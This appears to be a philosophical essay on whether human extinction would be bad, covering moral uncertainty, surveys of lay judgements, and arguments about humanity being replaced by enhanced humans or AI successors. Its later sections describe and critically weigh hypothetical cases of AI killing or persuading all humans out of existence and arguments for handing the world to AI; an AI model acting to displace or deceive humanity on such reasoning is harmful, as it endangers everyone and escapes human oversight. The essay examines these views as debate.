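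Survival and extinction might be imprecisely equal when total welfare is slightly negative, because humanity's own value is so different in kind from the welfare of individuals. We can model this in the ten-life example by giving humanity's own value a range, say from 1 to 7, and adding it to total welfare. Survival is better than extinction if the sum is positive for every number in the range, which is true when total welfare is 0 or more. It is worse if the sum is negative for every number, which is true at −8 and −10. At −2, −4 and −6, the sum is positive for some numbers and negative for others, so survival and extinction are imprecisely equal. A future with a total of −2 is still better than one with a total of −4.

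Fanciullo accepts that this is coherent, and he himself finds it hard to say whether futures just below zero are better or worse than extinction. But we now have to explain where imprecise equality ends, such as why survival would become worse than extinction at −8 rather than at −6 or −10. The range has two ends, so the model needs two numbers instead of the original view's one.

Fanciullo can think of one principled threshold at which survival becomes worse than extinction, the point where nobody has a life worth living. On this view, a future with nine bad lives and one good one would be imprecisely equal to extinction, and a future with ten bad lives would be worse. He rejects this threshold because it is hard to believe that making one person's life slightly better in a vast population could change our assessment so much.

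Defenders might reply that the boundary doesn't have to be sharp. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but some men are bald. If "worse than extinction" is vague in the same way, we shouldn't expect to find the first future in the series that is worse than extinction. Vagueness would explain why we can't find an exact boundary, but not why the vague region should lie around −8 rather than, say, −80 in a larger population.

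### Whether other values face the same difficulty

Fanciullo accepts that humanity might have a particular value even if we can't find out what it is, and he doesn't claim to have shown that additional value views are false. He concludes that we should be suspicious of a value whose weight we have no principled way to determine, especially since the welfare aggregation view gives straightforward answers in every case.

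But the same suspicion would apply to almost any view with more than one value. Most of us think we should keep our promises, but break one to prevent something bad enough. If missing a lunch you had promised to attend would spare a stranger a headache, we could lengthen the headache one minute at a time without finding a principled point at which it justifies breaking the promise. It would be strange to conclude from this that promises don't matter. Someone who cares about both equality and welfare also has to decide how much welfare to give up for more equality.

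The welfare aggregation view also depends on weights that are hard to justify. To add up welfare across lives, we have to decide how much pleasure makes up for a given pain and how good a life must be to be worth living. If animals count, we also have to compare their welfare with ours, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion about the future depended on how they did this. These choices involve the same kind of judgement that makes Fanciullo suspicious of additional value.

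He could reply that everyone who cares about welfare has to make those judgements, and that additional value views require one more. This is a reason to prefer the simpler view if the arguments for both are otherwise equally good. But Frick and others have argued independently that humanity is worth keeping for its own sake, and if their arguments are good, the difficulty of measuring humanity's value isn't much of a reason to reject them. The difficulty also affects only some choices between survival and extinction. If we expected future lives to be mostly good, or mostly horrible, we could choose without knowing exactly how much humanity is worth.

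### Uncertainty between moral theories

We may never be sure whether humanity has value of its own, or which theory of welfare is right. One popular proposal among philosophers is to treat this like any other uncertainty. If Pr(T₁) is our confidence in the first theory and V₁ is the value it gives to an outcome, the outcome's expected value is

Pr(T₁)V₁ + Pr(T₂)V₂ + …

If you think there is a 50% chance that humanity's own value is 6 and a 50% chance that it is 0, you should choose as if it were 3. Mogensen points out that someone who reasons this way will mostly act as if she were certain of a view that combines several values. For example, if she is 75% confident in total utilitarianism and 25% confident in a critical-level theory with a critical level of 4, she will act roughly as if the critical level were 1.

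Mogensen thinks moral uncertainty tends to make survival look less desirable. As far as he knows, no plausible theory treats inequality as good in itself, so any confidence that it is bad will count against outcomes that contain more of it. Similarly, a person who is unsure whether the critical level is zero or positive will act as if it were positive, and so give less value to future lives than a total utilitarian would.

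A larger problem arises when the stakes are much higher under one theory than under the others. Suppose we must choose between saving a million people now and cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. If only the deaths of people already alive matter, the cut in risk is worth 80 lives in expectation (8 billion × 10⁻⁸), so we should save the million. On the total view, the same cut is worth a hundred million lives by Bostrom's cautious estimate, so we should cut the risk.

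Suppose we are 95% confident in the first view and 5% confident in the second. On the first view, saving the million is better by about a million lives, or 950,000 when weighted by our confidence. On the second, cutting the risk is better by 99 million lives, or 4.95 million when weighted. We should therefore cut the risk, even though we think the second view is probably wrong. If we used Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² lives, a confidence of one in 10³⁶ in the second view would be enough.

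Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the method, which also doesn't reliably favour survival. If a total utilitarian expected future lives to be bad on average, equally large numbers would weigh in favour of extinction, and they could dominate the calculation in the same way.

The example is easy to calculate because both views measure value in lives. Theories such as average and critical-level utilitarianism are much harder to compare because they measure value differently. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argue that in large populations we may not need to know the exact exchange rate. Suppose everyone else has an average welfare of 2, and we can add a person with a welfare of 3. With a critical level of 4, adding her makes the world worse by 1, whatever the size of the population. On average utilitarianism, adding her makes the world better, but by less as the population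 grows. With nine other people, the average rises by 0.1, and with 999,999 others it rises by only a millionth. Whatever exchange rate we choose, far more will be at stake on the critical-level theory once the population is large enough.

This works only if the exchange rate doesn't depend on the size of the population, which Mogensen thinks is a bigger assumption than it may appear. William MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling theories that lack a common unit so that the values they assign have the same variance, which roughly means that they are equally spread out. This is meant to give equal influence to theories in which we are equally confident. They recommend rescaling separately for each choice, using only the options available at the time. When there are just two options, the difference in value between them is then the same size on every theory, so no theory can outweigh the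 others just by assigning larger values. If we applied this method to the choice between saving a million people and reducing the risk of extinction, we would follow the view in which we were 95% confident.

If every theory gets an equal say in each choice between two options, no theory can treat one such choice as more important than another. A total utilitarian thinks saving all of humanity matters vastly more than saving one person, but rescaling each choice separately would make the stakes the same in both.

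Accounting for moral uncertainty also can't give us a number for humanity's own value. Frick takes no stand on how strong our reason to preserve humanity is, so we can't multiply its strength by our confidence in his view. The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that when some theories only rank outcomes, we should ignore the size of the differences between outcomes in the others. This would let us include theories without numbers and prevent the largest numbers from dominating, but we would lose any information about how much is at stake.

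### How people judge extinction

Parfit thought the difference between near-extinction and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction, but he expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, and these participants then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers describe those who chose the second and third as finding extinction uniquely bad.

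Some participants read other versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in another, it left people unable to have children. A third version included a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In the last, humanity would have a very long and happy future, without war, crime or depression, unless everyone died. The table gives the percentage of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

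| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | US sample (855 people) | Oxford students (196 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues replicated the British study themselves with the US and student samples. Every increase was statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the US sample. They also surveyed 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 24 out of 28 found extinction uniquely bad on the basic question, and 35 out of 37 did so when the question described a very good future.

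Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The results also suggest that people care about the quality of the future, but in the version with a very good future, unlike the reminder, participants were also told that humanity was certain to recover from the smaller catastrophe and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some may have cared more about this loss than about the happiness of future people. No version described a future in which lives were barely worth living or slightly worse, so the results don't show how people would respond to Fanciullo's series.

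In a separate study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% considered extinction bad. Those who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse. When asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, participants on average answered near the middle of the scale.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat smaller majorities. In two US samples and one Chinese sample, 66–70% of participants said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and 6–10% said it would be good. The lower figures may reflect the wording, because participants could also answer "neither good nor bad". The reasons they found strongest included the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. On average, participants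 considered even painless extinction bad, though less bad than painful extinction.

Most people didn't think preventing extinction should be the top priority. Americans ranked it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In one US sample, the median participant put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% for prevention to become the top priority. Coleman and colleagues then gave some participants a short course in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value, but this didn't lead them to give extinction a higher priority. They may not have known how to apply the method to extinction, or they may have based their priorities on something else.

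Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* announced a survey of about 50 questions, which Torres invited philosophy professors and students to take. Several readers criticised the wording. One complained that many questions required predictions about the future that nobody was qualified to make. Another pointed out that "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean either that such a world would be good in itself or that it would be better than a world with people in it. Someone might accept only the second, since a lifeless world contains nothing good but could still be better than a world full of misery.

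## Replacement by a successor species or by machines

If humanity went extinct, beings with minds as rich as ours might take our place and live better lives than we do. These successors could make up for most of the loss in the eyes of someone who cares only about the welfare of future lives, but someone who cares about humanity itself, or about having human descendants, would still have a great deal to regret.

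The loss also depends on how the change happens. In gradual evolution, small inherited changes add up over hundreds of thousands of years until our descendants are no longer *Homo sapiens*. In chosen enhancement, people use genetic engineering, drugs or implants to make an equally large change within a few generations. In voluntary replacement, people stop having children and leave the world to artificial minds they have built. In violent replacement, the artificial minds kill everyone.

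| Ending | Loss in welfare | Loss on Frick's view | Loss on views based on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual evolution | None, if later lives are as good | Little, if our descendants keep our capacities | Little, since parents raise each new generation |
| Chosen enhancement | None, if enhanced lives are as good | Little, if enhanced people keep our capacities | More, if they stop caring about what we cared about |
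| Voluntary replacement | None, if the artificial minds live as well as we would have | Humanity itself | Human descendants, and any projects the artificial minds drop |
| Violent replacement | The rest of everyone's life, and any shortfall in later lives | Humanity itself | The same, and our heirs are our killers |

Evolution is the easiest of these endings to accept, because the change is so gradual that nobody is ever the last human being. Latin turned into Italian in much the same way, with each generation of children able to understand their parents. Finneron-Burns presumes that most people who study existential risk would see nothing particularly bad in this, since she expects a species that evolved from ours to have even greater capacities. That seems too hopeful, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and this can mean losing a capacity. Some fish that live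 in dark caves have lost their eyes. Our descendants could lose the ability to reason in the same way and end up like the Eloi in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*.

### Enhancement and species-relative value

Enhancement could take us just as far from *Homo sapiens* while people who remember ordinary human life are still alive. In *Humanity's End*, Agar opposes what he calls radical enhancement, which would take people well beyond the limits of human biology. He is responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, the sociologist James Hughes and Bostrom, who all welcome it. He warns that the most dramatic ways of increasing our mental powers could kill us, that very long lives might lack experiences of great value, and that enhanced people might tyrannise everyone else.

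Better technology or better laws might remove all these dangers, but Agar also has an objection that would remain if everything went as planned. It rests on what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species can rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. He argues that radical enhancement would probably produce beings who are not human. Their lives might lack much of what we rightly value, and we would have reason to reject the change however highly they rated the result. For example, finishing a marathon is an achievement for a creature with human legs and lungs, but someone who could run as fast as a car would have no reason to train for one and might not understand why we did.

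It isn't clear how far a person would have to change to leave the species. Someone with an artificial heart and a memory implant might still be able to have children with other humans. Even if the boundary were sharp, the fact that we are human doesn't show that we ought to remain human. Agar must also claim that what we value as human beings is worth keeping when we could exchange it for something else. Cohen's conservatism could supply that claim, but our values also include some openness to changing them. People take up religions, careers and parenthood knowing they will come to care about different things.

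Another difficulty is that species-relativism would have given our apelike ancestors a reason to object to us, if they had understood what their descendants would become. Agar could accept this, because we judge human life by human standards, so we can be glad that our ancestors changed and still not want to change as much ourselves. But his conclusion is then more limited than it first appears. It gives human beings a reason not to turn into something else, without counting against the lives of the beings who would result.

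*Why I am not a successionist* discusses a similar challenge. If its author approves of chimpanzees evolving into humans, some people have asked, why not also approve of an accurate but much faster simulation of a similar process? One answer is that people have less control over faster change. When change takes thousands of generations, each generation can correct some of its parents' mistakes. A change that takes twenty years leaves much less time to discover mistakes, and many people would see the things they had worked for disappear.

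Uploading, in which a computer takes over the work of a person's brain, may kill people rather than enhance them. Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* argues that it couldn't preserve anyone. If one computer could run a copy of your mind, a second could run another, and you would be in two places at once. Since a self can't be duplicated, neither copy would be you. If that is right, a population that uploaded itself to live longer would have died out and left replacements who remembered being human. Parfit would have been less troubled and would have classed the same event as enhancement, because he thought that what matters in survival is that our psychology continues, even if the later person isn't strictly the same one.

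### Terrible but not astronomically bad

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that if AI killed every human being it would be a devastating tragedy, but not an astronomically bad one. Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste assumes that human extinction would also end the chance of a great civilisation. Barnett calls the deaths of eight billion people horrifying, but he thinks that an AI civilisation would probably carry on and might spread between galaxies.

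We can test this by separating the two losses. Let *H* be the value that people now alive would lose by dying, and *F* the value of the future that humanity would otherwise have led. Let *q* be the value of the successor's future as a proportion of *F*. If humanity survives, the world gets *H* + *F*. If AI replaces us, it gets *qF*. The loss is therefore

H + F − qF = H + (1 − q)F,

plus whatever value humanity has for its own sake. Suppose that *F* is a million times *H*, which is modest by Bostrom's standards.

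| q | Loss, in multiples of H |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,001 |
| 0.5 | 500,001 |
| 0.99 | 10,001 |
| 0.999999 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | −9,999 (a gain) |

If the successor's future is 99% as good as ours would have been (*q* = 0.99), the lost 1% is worth ten thousand times as much as the lives of everyone on Earth. The loss is terrible without being astronomical only if *q* is almost exactly 1. If *q* is slightly lower, Bostrom's conclusion follows again, and if it is slightly higher, the calculation favours replacement.

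Having no idea whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours doesn't make the two equal in expectation, so Barnett couldn't use that ignorance to justify a best estimate of 1 for *q*. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the AIs would have no conscious experience, and that otherwise their future would be as good as ours, has an expected *q* of 0.99.

His distinction is more secure if the future is worth less. On Thorstad's simple model, with a 20% risk of extinction in every century, the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries. If *F* were 4*H* and *q* were 0.9, the loss would be 1.4*H*, most of it from the deaths. Someone who thinks that creating new happy lives is neutral could leave out the future term and reach Barnett's conclusion without estimating *q*.

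Barnett cares about the distinction because it affects whether slowing AI down is worthwhile. He expects AI to speed up medical research and save many lives, so delay would also lead to deaths. Suppose a pause would cause 100 million deaths through slower medical progress, but would cut the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point. If only the eight billion deaths count, the pause would save 80 million lives in expectation, fewer than the 100 million it would lose. If *q* is 0.99 and *F* is a million times *H*, the same reduction in risk is worth about 800 billion lives. Barnett complains that people who would accept billions of early deaths for a pause seem to care more about possible future humans than about the people now alive. They might do so because the future could hold so much more value, but their case then relies heavily on a future that may never happen.

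A civilisation led by humans could also create artificial minds, so the choice is not always between a human future and an artificial one. Bostrom's largest estimates of the value of our future assume that most of its inhabitants will be digital. For *q* to be greater than 1, the AIs would have to do better without us than humans and AIs would do together. Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman have considered a division of resources that gives 99.99% to digital minds with extremely good lives and 0.01% to humans. The digital minds would then have almost everything they could have had, without replacing humans.

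### What the successor would be like

A successor with no conscious experience would have a *q* of zero on the welfare view, however impressive its engineering. Bostrom has described a world full of complex structures but with nobody in it whose welfare matters. Some supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, see no need to worry about this. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of views about succession, they believe that conscious forms of intelligence would outcompete unconscious ones in evolution. They would have to show that consciousness makes a mind more effective, because an unconscious system that could plan and build equally well would be at no competitive disadvantage.

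In humans, consciousness seems closely connected to brain waves. *Should The Future Be Human?* observes that existing AIs have nothing like them, and that it is unclear whether minds based on deep learning would need them. It also discusses whether a successor would consist of distinct individuals. Millions of instances of one model already run at the same time, but a society of them might be more like a single hive mind than a nation. That would matter for welfare, because we would have to decide whether a million copies having the same experience were a million lives or one. It would matter even more to people who value friendship, disagreement or love, which need more than one mind.

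The successor's aims might also leave out much of what we value. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still learn physics, which helps with almost any goal, but it might have no use for music or philosophy. *Unpicking Extinction* summarises an argument from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that competition between AI systems could favour selfish ones that lack the kinship and moral norms that have restrained people. If these systems fought each other, they might waste the resources that were supposed to make their future valuable.

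Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most convinced that AI will kill everyone, has said that his view doesn't depend on preserving biological humans. He fears that nearly all the AIs we might build would fill the universe with things of much less value. He and Barnett therefore disagree mainly about *q*.

An estimate of *q* is very sensitive to the best cases. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the successor would have no conscious experience, a 50% chance that its future would be as good as ours, and a 10% chance that it would be five times as good. The expected value of *q* is then 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If we move 5 percentage points from the best case to the case with no conscious experience, it falls to 0.75. With *F* at a million times *H*, the expected loss rises from *H* to about 250,000*H*. Nobody has evidence good enough to choose between these two sets of probabilities. The successor's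 future could also contain more suffering than happiness, which would make *q* negative.

This uncertainty is a reason to wait. If humanity survives, it can still make way for a successor later if it finds that the successor would do much better, but nobody may be left to reverse the mistake if it makes way too soon. On Bostrom's figures, even a very long delay would lose little value, so people who expect *q* to be somewhat more than 1 still have a reason not to act on that expectation yet.

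### The case for stepping aside

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by Shiller, makes the fullest argument for voluntary replacement. He argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should arrange our own extinction to make room for them. He assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every respect that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to love, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out our ailments and vices. We grow old, want things we can't have, and treat each other cruelly because evolution shaped us to survive and reproduce, and a designer wouldn't have to copy these traits.

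Shiller then argues that we should make a small sacrifice if it would bring about a higher level of welfare for future generations. He supports this principle by comparing it with our views about climate change. Most of us think it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for our own profit. Yet a different policy would lead to different people being born, so those who suffer from climate change will owe their existence to the policy that harmed their world. If their lives are worth living, we can't say that the policy made them worse off. Shiller concludes that we must not choose a lower level of welfare for future generations over a higher one, which would also rule out refusing a small sacrifice to reach the higher level.

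Shiller argues against the view that we must not harm the future but have no duty to improve it. Nearly every policy with long-term effects does some harm and some good, he says, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly justify any such policy.

Unlike Bostrom's argument, this one doesn't assume that adding lives makes the world better. Many people who see no reason to create happy people still think that, if we are going to create someone, we should prefer a person who would have a better life. Shiller needs only this view and the assumption that artificial creatures count among the children we could have. He thinks it makes no moral difference that they would be made of silicon.

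His proposal rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end as one generation gave way to an artificial one, or as each human generation had fewer children than the last. The last humans need not be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial offspring. He claims that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, but he doesn't say that anyone has a duty to take part, and he allows that people may have a right to natural children.

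Shiller considers whether our imperfections make our lives better. Struggling against real limits may give a life depth, and getting whatever we wanted might leave us happy but aimless. He accepts this but finds it incredible that evolution gave us just the right amount of misery. We don't teach children to manage money badly so that they will enjoy getting out of debt. A designer could keep any limits that are good for a creature and leave out harmful ones such as cancer.

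He thinks it will be easier to build new creatures than to repair human bodies, which nobody designed for repair. Even if medicine could perfect human beings, they would need a lot of food and space, so the same resources would support fewer good lives.

He also considers the idea that we should keep humanity for the sake of diversity, as we keep gorillas and blue whales. He replies that artificial creatures could differ from each other far more than people do, and that we have greatly reduced the diversity of the natural world. If the species does have value in itself, a few small human communities would be enough to preserve it.

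This last concession brings Shiller surprisingly close to Frick, who wants humanity to last but not to grow. A few million humans living among trillions of happy artificial minds might fully satisfy Frick's reason for wanting humanity to last and give Shiller nearly everything he wants. But humanity would survive in that case, so the argument supports sharing the world with artificial minds more strongly than leaving it to them.

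Shiller treats our attachment to our own species as a bias, like favouring our own sex or race. Cohen gives us another way to understand it, since we can refuse to replace humanity without thinking that artificial lives matter less than ours, just as someone can refuse to destroy a statue to make a better one without being prejudiced against the new statue. A racist denies real people what he owes them, whereas beings we never create lose nothing. This answers the charge of prejudice, but not the comparison with climate change. The people who would exist under a better climate policy also lose nothing if we never create them, and we still think we should choose that policy. A conservative like Cohen has to explain why it is wrong to bring about worse lives through climate policy but permissible to do so by keeping humanity. One possible answer is that an ordinary human life, with ageing and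 disappointment, is good enough that we wrong nobody by passing it on, while a life on a ruined planet may not be.

He also accepts that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that we can make artificial minds, that we can know we have made them, that anything could replace our value, or that we owe much to future generations. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review essay, makes a similar point about three books that stop short of giving humanity's interests very low priority. It argues that certain principles, if correct, may require us to do so. We could accept this result as a revolution in ethics, or consider it so absurd that it refutes the principles.

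### Those who welcome successors

The idea is older than the present AI industry. In a 1989 article, the roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully predicted that the human race was in its last century and suggested ways to help the process along. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he thought we should welcome the machines as "the children of our minds". At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, according to the physicist Max Tegmark, whose account is repeated in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. The survey *Unpicking Extinction* lists the computer scientist Richard Sutton among those who have imagined humanity turning into another kind of being, but notes that few of them have worked out the idea in detail.

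Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks the purpose of developing advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea that he organised in New York in September 2025. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

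This argument depends mostly on the word "worthy". Nearly everyone can agree that a worthy successor would be better than an unworthy one, but it doesn't follow that we should want to be succeeded, or that anyone now building AI could tell whether a system was worthy. Moravec's image of children has a similar weakness. Parents usually hope their children will outlive them, but children can have lives of their own while their parents are still alive.

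*Why I am not a successionist* accepts that trying to build a worthy successor makes sense if human extinction is nearly inevitable. Otherwise, it favors having our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if this took longer and produced less total value. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza, 2024) also treats a successor as a last resort. If climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction, humanoid robots that had learned to imitate our most important characteristics might preserve our value and pass it on. The paper suggests letting an algorithm choose those characteristics.

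The calculation supports holding a successor to different standards depending on whether humanity could survive. If humanity is going to die out whatever we do, the successor's future only has to be better than nothing. If humanity could survive, the successor's future has to be better than *F* by enough to make up for everyone's death and for any value humanity has of its own. A successor that merely imitates us may not meet even the lower standard, because a robot could copy everything we do without feeling anything.

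*The Memetics of AI Successionism* attributes the appeal of these views to how painful the risks of AI are to think about, especially for people who help create them. An ideology that presents our replacement as heroic or inevitable relieves that discomfort, so we should expect such ideologies to appear and spread. People in the industry therefore have good reason to distrust their own enthusiasm. This isn't evidence that they are wrong, since believing that humanity is irreplaceable is comforting too.

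A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an essay critical of the movement, raises a harder problem for the critics. Once we have an account of what makes a future valuable, a future without humans could turn out to be more valuable by that account, so we shouldn't rule out every form of succession in advance. This is true if the account gives no weight to humanity itself, but anyone who values humanity as the particular thing it is, or who accepts species-relative value, has an account that does. Species-relativism may even imply that no single *q* exists, since a successor's future might be worth a tenth of ours by human standards and ten times ours by the successor's. Faggella would then need to explain why humans should decide by a standard that isn't theirs.

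### Killing, and deciding for everyone

We can't work out from these estimates whether it would be permissible to bring the replacement about. If *q* were 1.01, the calculation would give a gain of 9,999*H* even if AI had murdered every person on Earth. Most people don't think a surgeon may kill one patient to save five others with his organs, and a larger benefit to future beings doesn't obviously make it permissible to kill eight billion. A utilitarian might accept the killing if there were no other way to get the result. Everyone else can hold both that the later civilisation was very good and that killing us to make room for it was the worst crime in history.

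Torres doubts that an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, will destroy us, but has applied the three families of view about extinction to that possibility. If the AI used good arguments, without coercion, to persuade everyone to stop having children, the three families would disagree just as they do about any other voluntary end. If it attacked with drones and engineered diseases instead, Torres thinks the terror of knowing that everyone and everything was about to end could make this worse than an ordinary catastrophe. If it killed everyone instantly and painlessly, people who think extinction is bad only because of how it happens would have to decide whether death can harm a person who never feels it coming.

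These cases assume that the AI leaves nothing of value behind. Torres notes that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, like Bostrom and Ord, define humanity broadly enough to include nonbiological descendants, as long as they have at least our moral status. An AI that counted as such a descendant could kill every biological human without causing human extinction in this sense, though these philosophers could still condemn the killing.

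How a successor came to power is also evidence about its values. A commenter on *Unpicking Extinction* finds it hard to regard anyone who would murder him as a worthy successor, but sees nothing bad in humanity gradually turning into something else. An AI that killed billions of people who were no danger to it would have shown that it cared little about other minds, so we should lower our estimate of *q*. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many people alive today descend from conquerors who massacred their neighbours, and they may be as decent as anyone else. But we would have less reason to expect such a change from an AI that could keep the same goals indefinitely.

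Even a peaceful replacement could wrong people if only a few of them chose it. The technologist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks few people believe AI should take our place, but that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence". Couples who decide not to have children choose only for themselves, whereas a company that builds a successor to humanity chooses for everyone, including people who go on having children and must raise them in a world that belongs to someone else. Shiller writes about what it would be good for us to do "as a species", but a species has no way of making a decision. Billions of people would have to agree, and a majority couldn't consent on behalf of those who refused. So even if his argument gives each person a reason to consider stepping aside, it doesn't authorize anyone to hand over the world for the rest.

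## What humility about the human species asks of us

Shiller treats our attachment to our own species as a bias, and other critics say we need more humility about being human. "Species humility" isn't an established term, and people use similar phrases to mean different things. Scientific American's *How Far Should We Take Our Cosmic Humility* discusses how many other galaxies and planets there are. In *Humilities, Animalities, and Self-Actualizations in a Living Earth Community*, Waldau suggests that we need several forms of humility to live responsibly among other living things.

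Species humility could mean accepting any of four claims:

- Humans do not rank above other beings.
- Some of the things we value may be the wrong ones.
- We should restrain our power over the rest of the world.
- We may be an early stage in the history of minds.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. A vet might believe that a beetle matters as much as a person, yet have no doubts about her own values, want people to use every technology they have to cure wild animals of disease, and expect no wiser creature ever to evolve. A historian might suspect from reading the letters of kindly slave owners that her own generation is making some equally terrible mistake, yet think that humans outrank all other animals and always will, and want to dam every useful river. A farmer might leave his woods standing because he thinks God lent them to him for limited purposes, yet believe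 that God placed people above the animals, told them what is good, and will end history before any higher mind appears. An engineer might consider humans the finest beings so far, trust her own values completely, and want to use all our power to build machines that will surpass us.

Evidence for one claim may therefore have no bearing on the others. For example, if we learned that far greater minds would exist in a million years, it wouldn't follow that we should stop building dams.

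### Who chooses the standard

Paul Taylor's *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981) defends a life-centred ethics based on respect for nature. According to the course notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, he thinks all organisms, including humans, have the same inherent worth. This worth belongs to individual organisms, not to species or ecosystems, so humanity as a species doesn't have it. Taylor's equality therefore doesn't seem to give us a reason like Frick's to keep humanity going for its own sake.

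A common argument against human superiority is that we choose standards that suit us, such as language, science and technology. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (Klotz, 2026) describes an imaginary cheetah that can reason about evolution and concludes that speed is the most valuable trait a species can have. A blue whale might favour size. If we think these animals would be mistaking their own speciality for a general truth, we need to explain why we aren't doing the same with intelligence.

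The same bias can affect research. Harvard Gazette's *Human exceptionalism is at the root of the ecological crisis* (2025) reports a talk by the primatologist Christine Webb, who said that other species will inevitably look inferior if we measure the world "with a ruler made for humans". Publishers Weekly's review of her book, *The Arrogant Ape*, mentions experiments that compare caged chimpanzees with free people. Researchers could correct this by testing both in similar conditions. But even a fair test of reasoning wouldn't show that reasoning should determine a creature's rank.

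The lack of a neutral standard wouldn't make all organisms equal, because calling a person and a fern equal also compares them. Their value may be so different in kind that they are neither equal nor ranked one above the other, as with Einstein and Bach.

Taylor's equality is also hard to apply. He allows people to sacrifice the basic interests of wildlife for less basic human interests if informed people who respect nature would still refuse to give up the human ones. A Social Science Library discussion of his work objects that this contradicts his denial of human superiority. For instance, if people who respect nature would insist on building a concert hall in a meadow, the animals there could die so that humans could hear music.

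The philosopher Jeff Sebo criticises a narrower idea, human exceptionalism, which he describes in Norton Learning Blog's *Who Matters* (2026) as the presumption that "we always matter most and always take priority". A person can reject this and still think humans usually take priority. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo asks which nonhumans matter and how much, and he considers insects, AI systems and even microbes. Since we may never be certain which of them are conscious, he argues that anything with a non-negligible chance of mattering morally deserves consideration.

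A being that deserves consideration might still count for little, but there can be very many such beings. Suppose spraying a crop kills a billion insects. If there is a 1% chance that insects can suffer, and each would then suffer a ten-thousandth as much as a dying person, the expected harm equals the suffering of a thousand dying people (10⁹ × 0.01 × 0.0001). *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* warns that the combined interests of insects or AI systems might outweigh ours. Someone who gives up the idea that humans always come first therefore has to decide whether enough small interests can outweigh the survival of humanity.

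Smith (2026), in *Just Another Animal*, objects to Webb's book because he thinks that if we come to see ourselves as just another animal, we will behave like one. Smith chairs a centre on human exceptionalism at the Discovery Institute. He could be right about how some people would react, but they would be drawing the wrong conclusion. Humans can respond to moral reasons, and so have duties that a wolf doesn't, whether or not they rank above wolves. A doctor has duties that her patient doesn't, but this doesn't make the patient less important.

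### Whether intelligence is a success

Klotz also doubts that intelligence is as valuable for survival as we suppose. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria have existed for at least 2.7 billion years. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the animals that survived tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. Larger brains seem to help individual birds stay alive, but mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

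Klotz also argues that intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species that uses it. It took humans about 290,000 years to develop agriculture, and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks the best objection is that intelligence might also let us deflect the next asteroid, but replies that so far we have created new dangers faster than we have learned to control them.

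The comparison with horseshoe crabs is somewhat unfair because it sets one species against a whole lineage. Many shark species have died out while sharks as a group survived. Humans also belong to a long-lived group, the vertebrates, which includes sharks. A species can also destroy itself without intelligence. Deer on a small island can eat all the plants and starve, though intelligence makes it possible to do this kind of damage everywhere at once.

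Klotz accepts that understanding, beauty and moral thought may be valuable even if they don't help a species survive. Frick's case for preserving humanity rests on capacities like these, so it doesn't depend on whether intelligence is a good evolutionary strategy. Klotz's evidence is more of a problem for Bostrom's argument, which depends on humanity lasting long enough to realise its cosmic potential.

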